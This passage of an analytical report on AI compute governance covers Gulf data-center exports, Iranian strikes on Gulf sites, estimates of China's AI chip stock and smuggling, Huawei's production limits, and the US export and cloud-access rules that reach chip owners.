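A stronger argument for the exports is that American companies would run the data centers. If OpenAI and Oracle run Stargate UAE, the US government can order them to turn away a customer or stop running a model, as it could at an American site. The argument applies less well to Humain, which rents AMD chips to its own customers. It also depends on American companies continuing to run the sites, which no published condition guarantees.

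Critics worry that someone will divert the chips to China. David Sacks, as the White House's AI adviser, replied in 2025 that the servers sit in racks weighing about two tons, so an inspector can simply count them. This is a good answer for a few large campuses if inspections take place. The Bureau of Industry and Security keeps an export control officer in the UAE, and exporters must still record their shipments. The July rule also keeps the separate license requirements for dangerous users and uses.

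A Chinese company could rent the chips over the internet, and counting racks would not reveal it. To detect this, the operator has to know who its customers are and who owns them. The published rule names the organizations that may receive and use the hardware but contains no detailed standard for checking cloud customers. Any such standard would be in the unpublished security terms.

The host government could also use the sites as leverage by cutting the electricity, refusing visas to foreign staff or demanding access for its own agencies. The United States could respond by withholding spare parts and the next generation of chips, which would hurt within a year or two because older chips lose value quickly. OpenAI expects to have at least ten gigawatts in 2027, so the first 200 megawatts at Abu Dhabi would be no more than 2% of its capacity. A completed five-gigawatt campus that several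 American companies relied on would give the UAE far more bargaining power.

Some objections concern how Washington made its decision. Commerce says it will "favorably review" applications involving MGX, an Emirati state-backed investment firm. ChinaTechNews.com's *Trump admin export rule benefits UAE firm MGX* (2026) reports that MGX had made a $2 billion investment using a digital currency from a company affiliated with the Trump family. Senator Elizabeth Warren called for the commerce secretary to testify about the rule and its security risks. MGX still needs a license for each transaction, a weaker benefit than G42's exemption. But the financial connection makes it harder to trust that officials weighed the security risks impartially, especially when the terms are secret.

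Hancock reports that members of Congress were trying in November to add several bills to tighten chip controls to the annual defense bill. Mohammed Soliman of the Middle East Institute told her that the G42 and Humain deals rest on agreements between governments, which makes them less dependent on any one executive at Nvidia. The deals are still at risk because a later administration could rewrite the list of approved recipients.

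### Iranian attacks on Gulf data centers

Iran's war with the United States and Israel began in February 2026. In early March, Iranian drones damaged two Amazon data centers in the UAE and one in Bahrain. Iran's Revolutionary Guards claimed responsibility and said they had attacked Amazon for supporting the American military, according to *AWS 'Unable To Restore' Data Centers Hit By Iran Strikes* (Haranas, 2026). Amazon reported structural damage, power loss and water damage from firefighting.

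Six months later, Amazon's Bahrain region was still effectively offline. In the UAE, Amazon said it could not recover data that customers had stored only in one of the region's three availability zones (separate groups of data centers). *Iranian strikes on AWS facilities left customer data beyond recovery* (Markovic, 2026) also reports permanent data loss in Bahrain. Most customers had resumed work in other regions by restoring backups or copying data they could still reach. Amazon has not said how many AI chips it lost. Both regions opened as general cloud sites, Bahrain in 2019 and the UAE in 2022, so the number was probably tiny by world standards.

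In April Iran's armed forces released a video that threatened Stargate UAE and included what they said was a map of its location. Two people familiar with the project told Reuters that the site is near Al Dhafra Air Base, which hosts American troops and which Iran targeted during the war. The military ties with the United States that helped the UAE obtain the chips also make the campus a target.

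Six people familiar with the matter told Reuters that the UAE was revising the five-gigawatt project in response to the threat. Four of them said it would probably become a network of data centers across the country instead of one campus. Officials were considering underground buildings, air defenses and, for the most sensitive data, sites inside mountains. The first phase was expected to go ahead at its current site, with extra protection. G42 said the work was progressing as planned and that it continually reviews the details.

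Spreading the project across more sites would limit the damage from any one strike, but it would make the project less useful for large training runs. It would have much less effect on answering users' questions. Inspectors would also have more sites to visit, some of them inside protected government facilities.

The war has not stopped construction. The first Stargate buildings were ready for chips within the year OpenAI originally promised. They missed a third-quarter target set later, but the delay may have had causes other than the war. Epoch AI judged in April that a long crisis in the Strait of Hormuz probably wouldn't derail the world's compute buildout but could slow data center expansion and disrupt the Gulf's investment in AI. Gulf money also helps finance American data centers, so a prolonged war could affect compute far outside Iran's range.

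### The Gulf's share of the world's compute

According to Epoch AI's customs data, only about 18% of the compute added since 2022 went to countries other than the United States and China, and the Gulf can have received no more than a small fraction of that. The capacity due there by the end of 2026 includes 200 megawatts at Stargate UAE, Microsoft's 200-megawatt expansion, and Humain's first 100 megawatts with AMD. If all of it were already full of chips, it would hold about 605,000 H100e, at the GB200 ratio of 1,210 H100e per megawatt. Adding Microsoft's earlier licensed chips and all 35,000 of Humain's GB300s brings the total to 720,000.

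The world had about 44 million H100e in July 2026 and probably around 65 million by December, if the total was growing 2.5-fold a year. Even by this generous count, the Gulf would have only 1.1% of the world total. Its real share is probably well below 1%, because several of these sites had only just begun to open.

The table shows what might happen by the end of 2028 if the world total keeps growing at the same rate and the Gulf's chips do twice as much work per megawatt as GB200s. "Specific projects" are the full gigawatt of Stargate UAE, xAI's Saudi site, Microsoft's expansion and Humain's first phases with AMD and Nvidia. The last row assumes that all 11 gigawatts of Emirati and Saudi plans open by then, which is very unlikely.

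| Case | Gulf capacity | Gulf compute (million H100e) | World total (million H100e) | Gulf share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| December 2026, all due sites full | About 0.6 GW | 0.72 | 65 | 1.1% |
| End of 2028, specific projects | 1.9 GW | 4.6 | 406 | 1.1% |
| End of 2028, every plan complete | 11 GW | 26.6 | 406 | 6.6% |

The Gulf therefore has to build very quickly just to keep its share from falling. If the world's compute only doubled each year, the specific projects would reach 1.8% and the full plans about 10%.

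Gulf companies would own only part of the region's compute. If American companies kept 80% of the Abu Dhabi campus and Humain owned every chip at its sites, Gulf owners would hold about 4.2% of the world total in the most ambitious case. American hyperscalers could own much of the rest of the Gulf's compute, which would then count towards their share despite its location.

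## China's stock of AI chips

At the end of 2025, China probably had about 2 million H100e of AI chips within its borders, or a tenth of the world total. Chinese companies rented perhaps another million H100e abroad. The share inside China probably fell in 2026, because Chinese factories can't make chips fast enough to keep up with the rest of the world and American rules limit what Chinese companies can buy.

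### Where the chips come from

ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* adds up four sources of compute. The table compares each with the 20 million H100e that existed worldwide at the end of 2025.

| Source | Median (H100e) | 90% range | Share of world total | What the estimate leaves out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| American chips bought legally | 460,000 | 395,000–570,000 | 2.3% | H200s and other pending orders |
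| Chinese-designed chips | 904,000 | 560,000–1.1 million | 4.5% | The smallest designers |
| Smuggled chips | 452,000 | 194,000–1.35 million | 2.3% | Smuggling before 2024 |
| Chips rented abroad | 1,026,000 | 600,000–1.8 million | 5.1% | Nothing by design, but partly a guess |
| Total | 2.8 million | 1.8–4.8 million | 14% | Wear (broken chips still count) |

The figure for legal purchases is the most reliable because Nvidia and AMD report their sales. Chinese companies could buy Nvidia's A100 until October 2022, when the United States restricted it. Nvidia then sold them the A800 and H800, which had slower links between chips, until a second rule stopped those sales a year later. Nvidia sold about 1.5 million units of its next design for China, the H20, before the United States began requiring a license in April 2025. Those units count as only 224,000 H100e because the H20 does arithmetic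 slowly. But the H20 has so much memory bandwidth (the speed at which memory feeds the processor) that it may serve users better than an H100. The table therefore understates how well China can run finished models.

The rental figure is the least certain. Its largest unknown is a cluster in Johor, Malaysia, that involves Oracle and ByteDance, and the figure also includes an allowance for undiscovered rentals. ChinaTalk asked the four major American cloud companies how much of their compute serves Chinese customers, and none would say.

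A second ChinaTalk article instead estimated how much compute Chinese developers need to train and serve their models. It also arrived at about 2.8 million H100e, and the two authors compared notes only after finishing. The agreement is reassuring, but with ranges this wide, it may be partly luck.

Using Epoch AI's higher estimate for smuggling, 660,000 H100e, would raise the estimated stock inside China from 1.8 million to 2.0 million H100e. A reader's comment under ChinaTalk's article cites a Chinese government speech that put the country's AI compute at 1.59 million petaflops at the end of 2025. If that figure is for 16-bit arithmetic, in which an H100 reaches about one petaflop, it equals 1.6 million H100e.

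China's share therefore depends on whether the figure counts chips by owner, location or user. Chinese companies owned just over 5% of the world's compute by Epoch AI's count, which leaves out smuggled chips. About 10% was in China, and Chinese companies used perhaps 15%. The 15% includes chips rented from foreign cloud companies, and some of those chips are already counted in the hyperscalers' 71%.

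### How Huawei makes an accelerator

Huawei supplied over three-quarters of the Chinese-designed compute in ChinaTalk's count. The next-largest designers were Alibaba's T-Head, with 70,500 H100e, and Cambricon, with 44,000.

Huawei got many of its compute dies, the pieces of silicon that do a chip's arithmetic, from TSMC in Taiwan despite export controls. *Why China isn’t about to leap ahead of the West on compute* (Blablová and Rahman, 2025) cites an estimate that TSMC made more than 2 million of them for companies acting as fronts for Huawei. That would be enough for about a million Ascend 910Cs, Huawei's best chip of 2025, since each uses two dies.

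Huawei now depends much more on SMIC, China's leading chip manufacturer. SMIC cannot buy the most advanced lithography machines, which print circuits onto silicon. According to Epoch AI's September 2026 study of Huawei's roadmap, SMIC's best process in mass production fits 113 million transistors into a square millimeter, about half as many as the TSMC process that Nvidia uses for its new Rubin chips.

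SMIC also wastes more silicon. Blablová and Rahman reported in 2025 that fewer than half of its dies worked, compared with 90% at TSMC. Larger dies fail more often because each is more likely to contain a defect. If defects fall at random:

yield = e^(−defects per mm² × die area in mm²)

A defect rate that ruins half of all 665 mm² dies, the size used in Huawei's 910C, would ruin only about a third of 400 mm² dies. This is probably why Huawei chose the smaller size for its 2026 chip, the Ascend 950.

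The next component, high-bandwidth memory (HBM), is the scarcest. It consists of memory chips stacked on top of one another. Before American controls took effect in December 2024, Chinese companies stockpiled over 10 million foreign HBM stacks, enough for one to two million Ascend chips. Epoch AI expects the stockpile to run out in 2026, and CXMT, China's largest memory maker, has only begun to produce HBM in quantity.

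Huawei has responded by building different chips around whatever memory it can get. Epoch AI estimates this mix for 2026:

| Chip | Memory | Units |
|---|---|---|
| Ascend 950PR | Slower, more common memory, probably Chinese | 750,000 |
| Ascend 910C | Foreign HBM, stockpiled or smuggled in 2025 | 430,000 |
| Ascend 950DT | Chinese HBM | 240,000 |
| Ascend 950DT | Smuggled HBM | 80,000 |
| Total | | 1.5 million |

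The 950PR handles prompt processing, the first stage of answering a user, which needs a lot of arithmetic but less memory bandwidth. Huawei saves its HBM for the 950DT, which is better at generating the answer. That stage needs more bandwidth because the chip must read the model's weights again for each new token.

A packaging company then mounts the dies and memory together on a base that carries thousands of tiny connections. A mistake here can ruin several good parts, and the loss grows as packages get larger. Packaging matters more each year for Huawei because it plans to quadruple performance per chip by 2028, while SMIC's next process adds only about 20% to transistor density. Most of the improvement therefore has to come from larger dies or more dies in each package.

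Huawei's chips are also slower than Nvidia's. A 950DT does about half as many 8-bit operations per second as Nvidia's four-year-old H100. At 4-bit precision, which companies increasingly use to run models, Nvidia's B300 is almost seven times as fast as a 950. Epoch AI expects Nvidia's best chip to be about 17.5 times as fast as Huawei's in 2027.

Huawei's 2026 chips total about 880,000 H100 equivalents, compared with an expected 23 million for Nvidia. Even at the extremes of Epoch AI's ranges, Huawei's output would be at most 6% of Nvidia's.

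### Can Huawei catch up?

To see what China could sustain without foreign memory, Epoch AI also modeled Huawei's output using only Chinese HBM. It splits the gap with Nvidia into two parts:

gap in compute = gap in usable memory × gap in compute per gigabyte of memory

| | Usable memory | Compute per gigabyte | Total compute |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2026 | 73 times | 2.7 times | almost 200 times |
| 2028 | 11 times | 9 times | about 100 times |

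China's memory shortage should ease as CXMT expands, but by then Nvidia's chips will deliver far more compute per gigabyte of memory. Huawei would make chips equivalent to just under 1 million H100s in 2028.

Epoch AI tested how much this conclusion depends on memory supply. If Huawei smuggled ten times as much HBM in 2028 as it could get from Chinese suppliers, at a cost of over $40 billion, it would still make only 11% as much compute as Nvidia. Under very optimistic assumptions about Chinese memory production in 2030, Huawei would make 12 to 18 million H100e that year, at most 18% of what Epoch AI expects Nvidia to make in 2028.

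Huawei compares better on memory bandwidth than on arithmetic. With Chinese HBM alone, the gap in total bandwidth shrinks from 71 times in 2026 to 32 times in 2028. Epoch AI assumes a 950DT will cost around $20,000, half as much as a B300, which would give the two chips the same bandwidth per dollar. Huawei's new SuperPoD also links up to 8,192 chips into one system, while Nvidia's standard rack links 72. But the SuperPoD's chips share connections that can become congested, and Huawei hasn't published figures showing how well the system works.

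Huawei's software is another weakness. DeepSeek, a leading Chinese AI developer, tried to train a model on Ascend chips but went back to Nvidia's, even though Huawei had sent engineers to help. Ascend chips have done better at running finished models. In December 2026 DeepSeek said that Ascend 950 chips were handling substantial live traffic for its V4.1 Flash model, according to TechNode's *DeepSeek opens production inference code for Huawei Ascend chips*. DeepSeek didn't say how many chips it was using, so its statement is better evidence that the chips work than of how many it has.

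### The Horinger data center

Huawei's campus at Horinger, in Inner Mongolia, illustrates how these limits affect a single site. In November 2026 Epoch AI estimated that the campus had 7% of the computing capacity of SpaceX's Colossus 2. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* lists 81,000 H100 equivalents in operation since August, which is 5.5% of the 1,475,000 listed for Colossus 2. The 7% figure is consistent with the 104,000 H100 equivalents that Epoch AI expects at Horinger once another building opens in late December.

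Workers began clearing land in October 2023, and the first building was running 20 months later, which is not especially slow. The site has 170 megawatts of power for its computers, enough for about 206,000 H100e with Nvidia GB200s but less than half that with older Ascends. Epoch AI projects only 141,000 H100e there in early 2028, although one report suggests the campus could eventually have 50 buildings.

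Electricity and land are therefore not the main constraints at Horinger. China could build many more sites like it but would need chips to put in them.

### New American rules on sales to China

The United States loosened its rules on direct sales to China in January 2026. Before then, officials' default was to refuse any license to export chips as powerful as Nvidia's H200 there. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) replaced that default with case-by-case review for the H200, its equivalents and weaker chips.

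The exporter must certify that American customers have enough supply and that the Chinese order won't take manufacturing capacity from them. A laboratory in the United States must test the chips before they leave. The rule's text in the Federal Register also caps shipments of each product to China and Macau at 50% of the number shipped to American customers, and requires the buyer to screen anyone who uses the chips remotely. Nvidia doesn't publish H200 sales separately, so outsiders can't work out how many the cap allows. Covington's *U.S. Commerce Department Revises License Review Policy* (2026) notes that the easier review covers only exports from the United States. Shipments from other countries and transfers within China still face a presumption of denial.

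The Council on Foreign Relations' *China's AI Chip Deficit* warned that 3 million H200s would give China more compute than its own factories could produce until at least 2028. Those chips would also have more than doubled the stock inside the country.

Beijing was reluctant to allow purchases of Nvidia's H200. In January, investingLive's *US eases Nvidia H200 export rules to China under strict conditions* (2026) reported that China would permit them only in "special circumstances". Roy's *Nvidia H200 Chip China Export Review Process Eased by the US* (2026) reported that David Sacks said China was rejecting the chip. ChinaTalk left H200s out of its count because the orders were still in "regulatory limbo".

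Washington then turned to Chinese companies' purchases outside China. On May 31 it confirmed that a company needs a license to buy advanced chips if its ultimate parent is headquartered in China, even if the company itself is elsewhere, according to Tech Times' *BIS Closed China AI Chip Loophole* (2026). Officials disagreed about whether this closed a gap. Lawyers told Liu that the document mostly clarified existing restrictions (*What does Washington's latest AI chip guidance mean for Chinese tech firms?*, 2026). It had been unclear whether some of the earlier guidance still applied, because it had been restated in the AI Diffusion Rule, which the government never enforced.

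### Chips that Chinese companies rent abroad

The May guidance covered buying chips but not renting them. Until November 2026 a Chinese company could generally rent advanced American chips in a foreign data center, subject to checks on sanctions and on how it used the chips. ByteDance could therefore use Nvidia hardware in Malaysia that it could not import into China.

The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) ended that general permission when it took effect on November 19. It requires a license to send advanced chips to any foreign data center that the exporter knows will provide "significant" computing power to a company headquartered in China, Macau or another country under an American arms embargo. Officials will decide applications case by case.

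Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) explains that the threshold is 12 million units of total processing performance. This measure multiplies a chip's speed, in trillions of operations per second, by the number of bits in each operation. An H100 does about 2,000 trillion 8-bit operations per second, so:

12,000,000 ÷ (2,000 × 8) = 750 H100s

That is less than a thousandth of the compute that ChinaTalk estimates Chinese companies rent. The limit applies to the combined total when an operator links several data centers into one system, so splitting a cluster between two connected buildings would not avoid it.

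Data centers that already serve Chinese companies above the threshold have until February 17, 2027 to get a license or "face future export restrictions". Morrison Foerster thinks some of the rule's claims about whether these earlier arrangements were legal could be challenged. The rule applies to foreign operators because of the American technology in their chips, so Nscale's planned data center for ByteDance in Norway could need a license even though no American cloud company is involved.

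The rule has a large exception for commercial recommender systems, which choose what users of an online shop or social network see next. Recommenders probably account for much of ByteDance's computing. To apply the exception, a cloud operator has to tell a recommender from a language model, which is hard for companies like CoreWeave that can't easily see what their customers run. The rule also appears not to cover chips that stay in the United States, because renting those to a Chinese company involves no export.

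The same rule requires licenses for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, where the bureau sees an unacceptable risk of diversion. American companies are exempt if the exporter reports the shipments. A Malaysian neocloud now needs a license for chips that Microsoft could install in Malaysia without one, which may shift chip ownership in those countries towards the hyperscalers.

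### Evidence on smuggling

Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) gives the most detailed estimate of smuggling. Its median estimate is 660,000 H100e, with a 90% range of 290,000 to 1.6 million. At the top of that range, most of China's AI compute would have been smuggled.

Epoch AI made the estimate in two ways. The first starts from indictments and press investigations, which allege that about 282,000 H100e were diverted or disappeared. Two cases account for most of that total. In one, American prosecutors accuse employees of the server maker Supermicro of diverting $2.5 billion of Nvidia hardware, which Epoch AI converts to 141,000 H100e, to a front company that sent servers on to China. In the other, Megaspeed, a cloud company in Singapore, imported at least 136,000 Nvidia GPUs, but Nvidia's inspectors found hardware equivalent to about 86,000 at its sites. The missing 50,000 would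 amount to 111,000 H100e, but nobody has shown publicly that they reached China, and Epoch AI allows for the possibility that none did.

Epoch AI then adjusts for false allegations and undetected smuggling. It assumes that authorities and journalists have discovered between 10% and 80% of the total, which explains much of the wide range. This method gives a median of 530,000 H100e.

The second method multiplies the number of dealers selling restricted chips inside China by the number each sells, and gives a median of 700,000. Reporters can find these dealers fairly easily because selling the chips is not illegal in China. The two methods share a few cases but rest mostly on different evidence, so their rough agreement makes it unlikely that smuggling is trivial, though it doesn't narrow the range much.

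On December 3, 2026, Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, told the Senate Banking Committee that he believed "computers are being smuggled with our chips in it" (Mollman, *Jensen Huang meets Senate scrutiny over AI and national security*, 2026). He had not previously acknowledged that smugglers were getting Nvidia's advanced chips into China, according to NPR's *What we learned from Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Senate testimony* (2026). Huang blamed a "very complicated" supply chain, according to The Straits Times' *Nvidia chief Jensen Huang acknowledges chip smuggling in bruising Senate grilling* (2026), and maintained that Nvidia had complied with export controls.

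Senators asked about Nvidia's sales to Megaspeed and about Huang's undisclosed relationship with one of its former executives (Hendrix, 2026, *Transcript of Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Testimony Before the Senate Banking Committee*). The committee also authorized a subpoena for Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick if he does not appear voluntarily on December 17 (Mollman and Feldman, 2026, *Jensen Huang hearing*). Huang's admission makes it harder to argue that smuggling is a myth, because Nvidia has the best view of where its products go, but it doesn't help in choosing between the estimates of 290,000 and 1.6 million.

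### Whether China's share is rising or falling

Erich Grunewald, who co-wrote an earlier estimate of chip smuggling, forecast that China would acquire about 320,000 B300-equivalents in 2026, with a 90% range of 150,000 to 600,000. If each counts as 2.5 H100e, the central estimate is about 800,000 H100e.

| Source | Grunewald's forecast for 2026 (H100e) | Later evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Legally imported H200s | 480,000 | Deliveries unclear |
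| Huawei's chips made in China | 200,000 | About 880,000 for all Ascends, by Epoch AI's estimate |
| Smuggled chips, and Ascends made abroad through proxies | 120,000 | 480,000 smuggled in 2025, by Epoch AI's estimate |

The forecast was probably too low for Huawei. Grunewald expected the HBM shortage to limit production, and it did limit the 910C and 950DT. But the 950PR doesn't use HBM, and it adds about 380,000 H100e, almost twice what Grunewald expected from all of Huawei's domestic production. If Epoch AI is right, Huawei alone exceeded the forecast for all sources combined, though not the top of the forecast's range. The H200 figure looks too high given Beijing's resistance, but nobody outside the companies and governments involved seems to know how many H200s arrived.

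By a rough calculation, China's share of the world's total AI compute would fall from 10% at the end of 2025 to between 5.5% and 8.5% a year later. In a low case, China adds Huawei's 880,000 H100e, 200,000 from other Chinese designers, 100,000 smuggled and no H200s. In a high case, smuggling doubles from its 2025 level and all of Grunewald's H200s arrive. Across the two cases, China adds 1.2 million to 2.5 million H100e in 2026. If Nvidia's 23 million H100e are 60% to 70% of the world's new compute, the world adds 33 to 38 million.

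To keep its share at 10%, China would have needed at least 3.3 million H100e in 2026, almost four times Huawei's output. The 3 million H200s that the Council on Foreign Relations warned about would have been enough.

Epoch AI's customs data, which extend into 2026, suggest a larger stock. In these data, China accounts for about 10% of all compute added since 2022. Liang's figures put the world total in 2026 at about 44 million H100e, so China would have over 4 million, well above the high case. Smuggling near the top of Epoch AI's range could explain part of the difference, as could large H200 deliveries or a world total below 44 million. The American share of new compute rose to 78% in the first half of 2026, which left less for other countries, including China. China's share is therefore more likely to have fallen than risen, but its level is uncertain by a factor of about two.

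The share that Chinese companies use is harder to judge. Grunewald expected ByteDance's largest cluster with Oracle to reach about 250,000 B300-equivalents by the summer of 2026. That would be 625,000 H100e, more than half of ChinaTalk's estimate for all foreign rentals. Rentals may therefore have kept up with the growth of the world's AI compute until the November rule. If officials refuse most licenses, Chinese companies will lose what has probably been their largest source of advanced chips.

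### Who holds the chips inside China

No public estimate divides the Chinese stock by owner. Epoch AI groups all Chinese buyers together and has left a breakdown for later. ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent placed many of the orders for Nvidia's China-specific chips, and all three have projects in Southeast Asia. Huawei owns the chips at Horinger, so, like Google, it both designs and runs accelerators. Alibaba and Baidu also design their own chips.

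Ownership seems to be more spread out than in the United States. Blablová and Rahman wrote in 2025 that dozens of developers shared China's limited supply of chips, which made it harder for any one developer to assemble enough for a frontier model. Even Meituan, best known for food delivery, says it trained a trillion-parameter model on 50,000 Chinese accelerators. Tech Buzz China's *The DeepSeek Leak and China’s AI Hardware Claims* reports this claim and examines whether it is plausible. If the accelerators were 910Cs, they would equal about 38,000 H100e, or 2% of the stock inside China at the end of 2025.

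Far fewer companies design the AI chips in China than own them. According to ChinaTalk, Nvidia designed about 49% of the compute in the country, counting smuggled chips, and Huawei designed 39%. Huawei's share is growing, which gives it some influence over which of its Chinese rivals can expand.

The Chinese government has considerable power over all of these owners. It can decide which foreign chips they may buy, and in 2025 it restricted imports of the H20 after the US government had allowed sales to resume. It funds much of the domestic industry through investment funds and subsidies, and urges companies to use Chinese chips. It also plans where computing capacity goes. *More Than Meets the AI* (Hanso, 2025) describes the state's "East Data, West Compute" project, which set a national target of 300 exaflops for 2025. That target is for 32-bit arithmetic, so it can't be compared directly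 with H100e.

Beijing's power has limits in practice. Dealers openly sell smuggled Nvidia chips, and Chinese developers still prefer Nvidia's hardware when they can get it, so the government either tolerates the trade or can't easily stop it. Beijing can give ByteDance orders about a cluster in Malaysia, but the Malaysian authorities, the cloud company and now Washington can each cut ByteDance off. Inside China, the Chinese government could restrict how dozens of owners use their chips. American officials can influence how many more chips those owners get, but they have almost no way to locate or switch off the chips already there.

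## Which controls reach which owners

American officials have little control over the chips already in China, and chips already installed elsewhere are also hard to control, though less so. Nvidia could refuse CoreWeave's next order, for example, but only CoreWeave, a landlord or a customer could stop the chips CoreWeave already runs. Most controls, over new chips or installed ones, require an American company as supplier, operator or tenant, so the owner's identity often matters less than who else is involved.

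### The case for governing through compute

Two papers from 2024 made the modern case for controlling AI through its hardware. Sastry and colleagues explained why chips are easier to govern than data or algorithms. In *Governing Through the Cloud*, Heim, Fist, Egan and colleagues argued that cloud companies could exercise much of this control, since most AI developers rent their compute. A cloud company would protect its customers' models from theft, keep records of who uses large amounts of compute, verify what those customers are doing, and cut off any that break the rules.

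Sara Hooker (2024), in *On the Limits of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy*, argued that the relationship between a model's training compute and its risk is uncertain and keeps changing. Lennart Heim and Leonie Koessler (2024), in *Training Compute Thresholds*, defended thresholds as a first filter for identifying models that regulators should examine more closely. Hooker's criticism is strong against rules that treat training compute as a measure of danger, but weaker against cutting off compute in an emergency, because even a model trained with little compute needs chips to run on.

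### Refusing new chips

A chip designer such as Nvidia can refuse to sell without any new law, and the effect begins with the next delivery, although a refusal might breach a contract or attract antitrust regulators. Further up the supply chain, TSMC makes nearly all advanced accelerators outside China, including Google's and Amazon's, and three companies (SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron) make nearly all the high-bandwidth memory. If one of these suppliers refused to serve a designer, the effect might not reach data centers for months, because many chips would already be in production.

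The US government has rules for both chip manufacturing and memory. TSMC made dies for front companies for Huawei, which showed that manufacturers can't rely on their customers' word. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Due Diligence Measures for Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits* (2025) therefore made manufacturers and packaging companies presume that an advanced processor is a restricted data center chip unless they can show otherwise. This is easiest if the US government has approved the chip's designer. For other designers, they can use evidence such as a low transistor count, but Morrison Foerster report that the November 2026 rule on remote access narrowed these options, depending on where the designer or its parent company is based.

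The main change to memory controls came in December 2024. Covington's *U.S. Department of Commerce Strengthens Export Controls on Advanced Computing* (2024) explains that the U.S. government added high-bandwidth memory to its control list and extended its authority to more products made abroad. The extension matters because the memory makers SK Hynix and Samsung are South Korean.

Refusing new chips reduces an owner's share quickly when the world's compute is growing 2.5-fold a year:

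share after t years = starting share ÷ 2.5^t

An owner with 5% of the world's compute would have 2% after one year and 0.8% after two, but it would still have every chip it started with. According to 3DTested's *Nvidia defiant over backdoors and kill switches in GPUs*, Nvidia says its GPUs contain "no kill switches", so the company can't turn off a chip it has already sold.

### Export licenses and their conditions

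The Commerce Department can impose a license requirement within days. In April 2025 it imposed one on Nvidia's H20 by letter, and the November 2026 rule took effect three days after officials released the text. Granting permission takes much longer, as the Gulf states found. A license lets the government attach conditions on security, reporting and customers.

Many foreign owners don't need a license, however. The US government formally repealed the unenforced AI Diffusion Rule in November 2026, and the remaining license requirements cover countries under arms embargoes, certain other groups of countries, and the five that officials consider likely smuggling routes. A data center in France or Norway can generally import Nvidia's chips without a license, so Washington can't use licensing to impose conditions on it.

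The November rule makes an exception for foreign data centers that rent large amounts of compute to Chinese companies, and it applies to some chips that are already installed. According to the Bureau of Industry and Security, a data center's owner or operator needs a license if the data center starts serving such a customer after its chips arrive. Morrison Foerster notes that this applies even if the company holding the chips had no part in the original export.

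The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) concluded in 2009, and again in 2014, that providing cloud computing was not an export, according to *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026), by the law firm Wiley. The firm thinks the new rule on remote access narrows that position but doesn't completely overturn it.

American officials can't easily enter a Malaysian data center and disconnect a customer. If the operator ignores the rule, their main sanction is to restrict its future chip imports. They may also penalize countries that tolerate evasion, for instance by limiting imports from them or requiring licenses for more of their chips. This control over installed chips therefore relies on the threat of withholding new ones, which is serious for a cloud company that wants to grow but much weaker against an owner that already has all the chips it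 needs.

### Customer checks and workload monitoring

A cloud company can learn a good deal about a customer without reading its code. Billing records show how many chips the customer rented and for how long, which gives a rough estimate of the largest model it could have trained:

operations = chips × peak speed × share of peak achieved × seconds

For example, 10,000 H100s running for 30 days at 40% of their 16-bit speed perform about 10²⁵ operations, the level at which the EU's AI Act presumes a model poses systemic risk. A customer could hide the total by splitting the work among three cloud companies, each of which would see only a third. The record-keeping that Heim, Fist, Egan and colleagues propose would catch this only if someone combined the companies' records.

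American policy on such records has weakened since 2023. President Biden's executive order that year required companies to report very large clusters and training runs to the government, but President Trump revoked it in January 2025. The Commerce Department had also proposed in January 2024 that American cloud companies verify their foreign customers and report any that trained powerful models.

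That proposal seems to have stalled, since the Cloud Security Act, introduced in June 2026, would do much less. It would let cloud companies voluntarily report suspected misuse to the Commerce Department, according to IANS's *Cloud bill targets China AI loophole* (2026). One sponsor said companies need "legal clarity" to do this, which suggests some fear legal trouble if they report a customer.

The November 2026 rule is stricter, but only for data centers abroad. Their operators must investigate whether anyone in China owns or controls a customer, directly or indirectly. Foreign cloud companies may therefore have to check some customers more thoroughly than American companies do at home.

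### Suspending an account

An operator can disconnect a customer within minutes, and cloud contracts usually allow this for security risks or illegal use. Deciding to do it takes longer. In 2025 Microsoft took about seven weeks to disable some services for an Israeli military unit after the Guardian reported that the unit was storing recordings of Palestinians' phone calls on Microsoft's cloud.

Sanctions can speed up a provider's decision to cut off a customer. In July 2025 Microsoft cut off Nayara Energy, an Indian oil refiner partly owned by Russia's Rosneft, a few days after the EU sanctioned it. Nayara sued in Delhi, and Microsoft restored the services about a week after cutting them off. These were office services rather than AI chips, but the case shows that EU sanctions can affect a customer in India through an American company.

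A neocloud has less freedom to suspend its main tenant. CoreWeave could disconnect Microsoft, but doing so would put two-thirds of its 2025 revenue at risk and perhaps cause it to default on the loans that Microsoft's payments support. CoreWeave also may not know which of Microsoft's customers caused the problem. Microsoft would be better placed to find and suspend that customer.

### Emergency government orders

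The best recent example of an emergency order is the American export-control order that led Anthropic to switch off two models for users worldwide in June 2026. The government had to deal with only one company, even though several companies owned the chips the models ran on. The order concerned foreign access, so it doesn't show whether officials could make an American lab stop serving customers in the United States.

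Congress wrote most of the government's other emergency powers for different emergencies. The International Emergency Economic Powers Act lets the president, after declaring a national emergency, block transactions that involve foreign interests. It would be well suited to use against a foreign customer but awkward to use against an American company's own model. California's legislature passed a bill in 2024 that would have required operators of large clusters to be able to shut down a customer's training run promptly, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it.

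Some other countries have clearer powers. Australia's Security of Critical Infrastructure Act, for example, lets the government direct the operators of certain data centers during a serious cyber incident. This power applies only inside Australia, so the government could not use it on the American sites of IREN, an Australian neocloud.

### Cutting the power

Landlords, utilities and host governments can cut a site's electricity, whoever owns the chips. This is the bluntest control, because it stops every customer in the building. It may not work immediately, because data centers can switch to backup power. About 60 in northern Virginia did so in July 2024 after a transmission line fault, according to the North American Electric Reliability Corporation, which oversees grid reliability. Some AI sites also generate their own electricity. xAI used gas turbines at Colossus 1, so a utility alone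 could not have shut it down.

Cutting a site's power therefore requires cooperation from someone at the site or from the police. In 2025, Texas passed a law requiring large new power users, including data centers, to reduce demand during grid emergencies. The law is meant to keep the grid reliable, but it also means some new AI sites will already have procedures for shutting down on request.

### Location checks and the Chip Security Act

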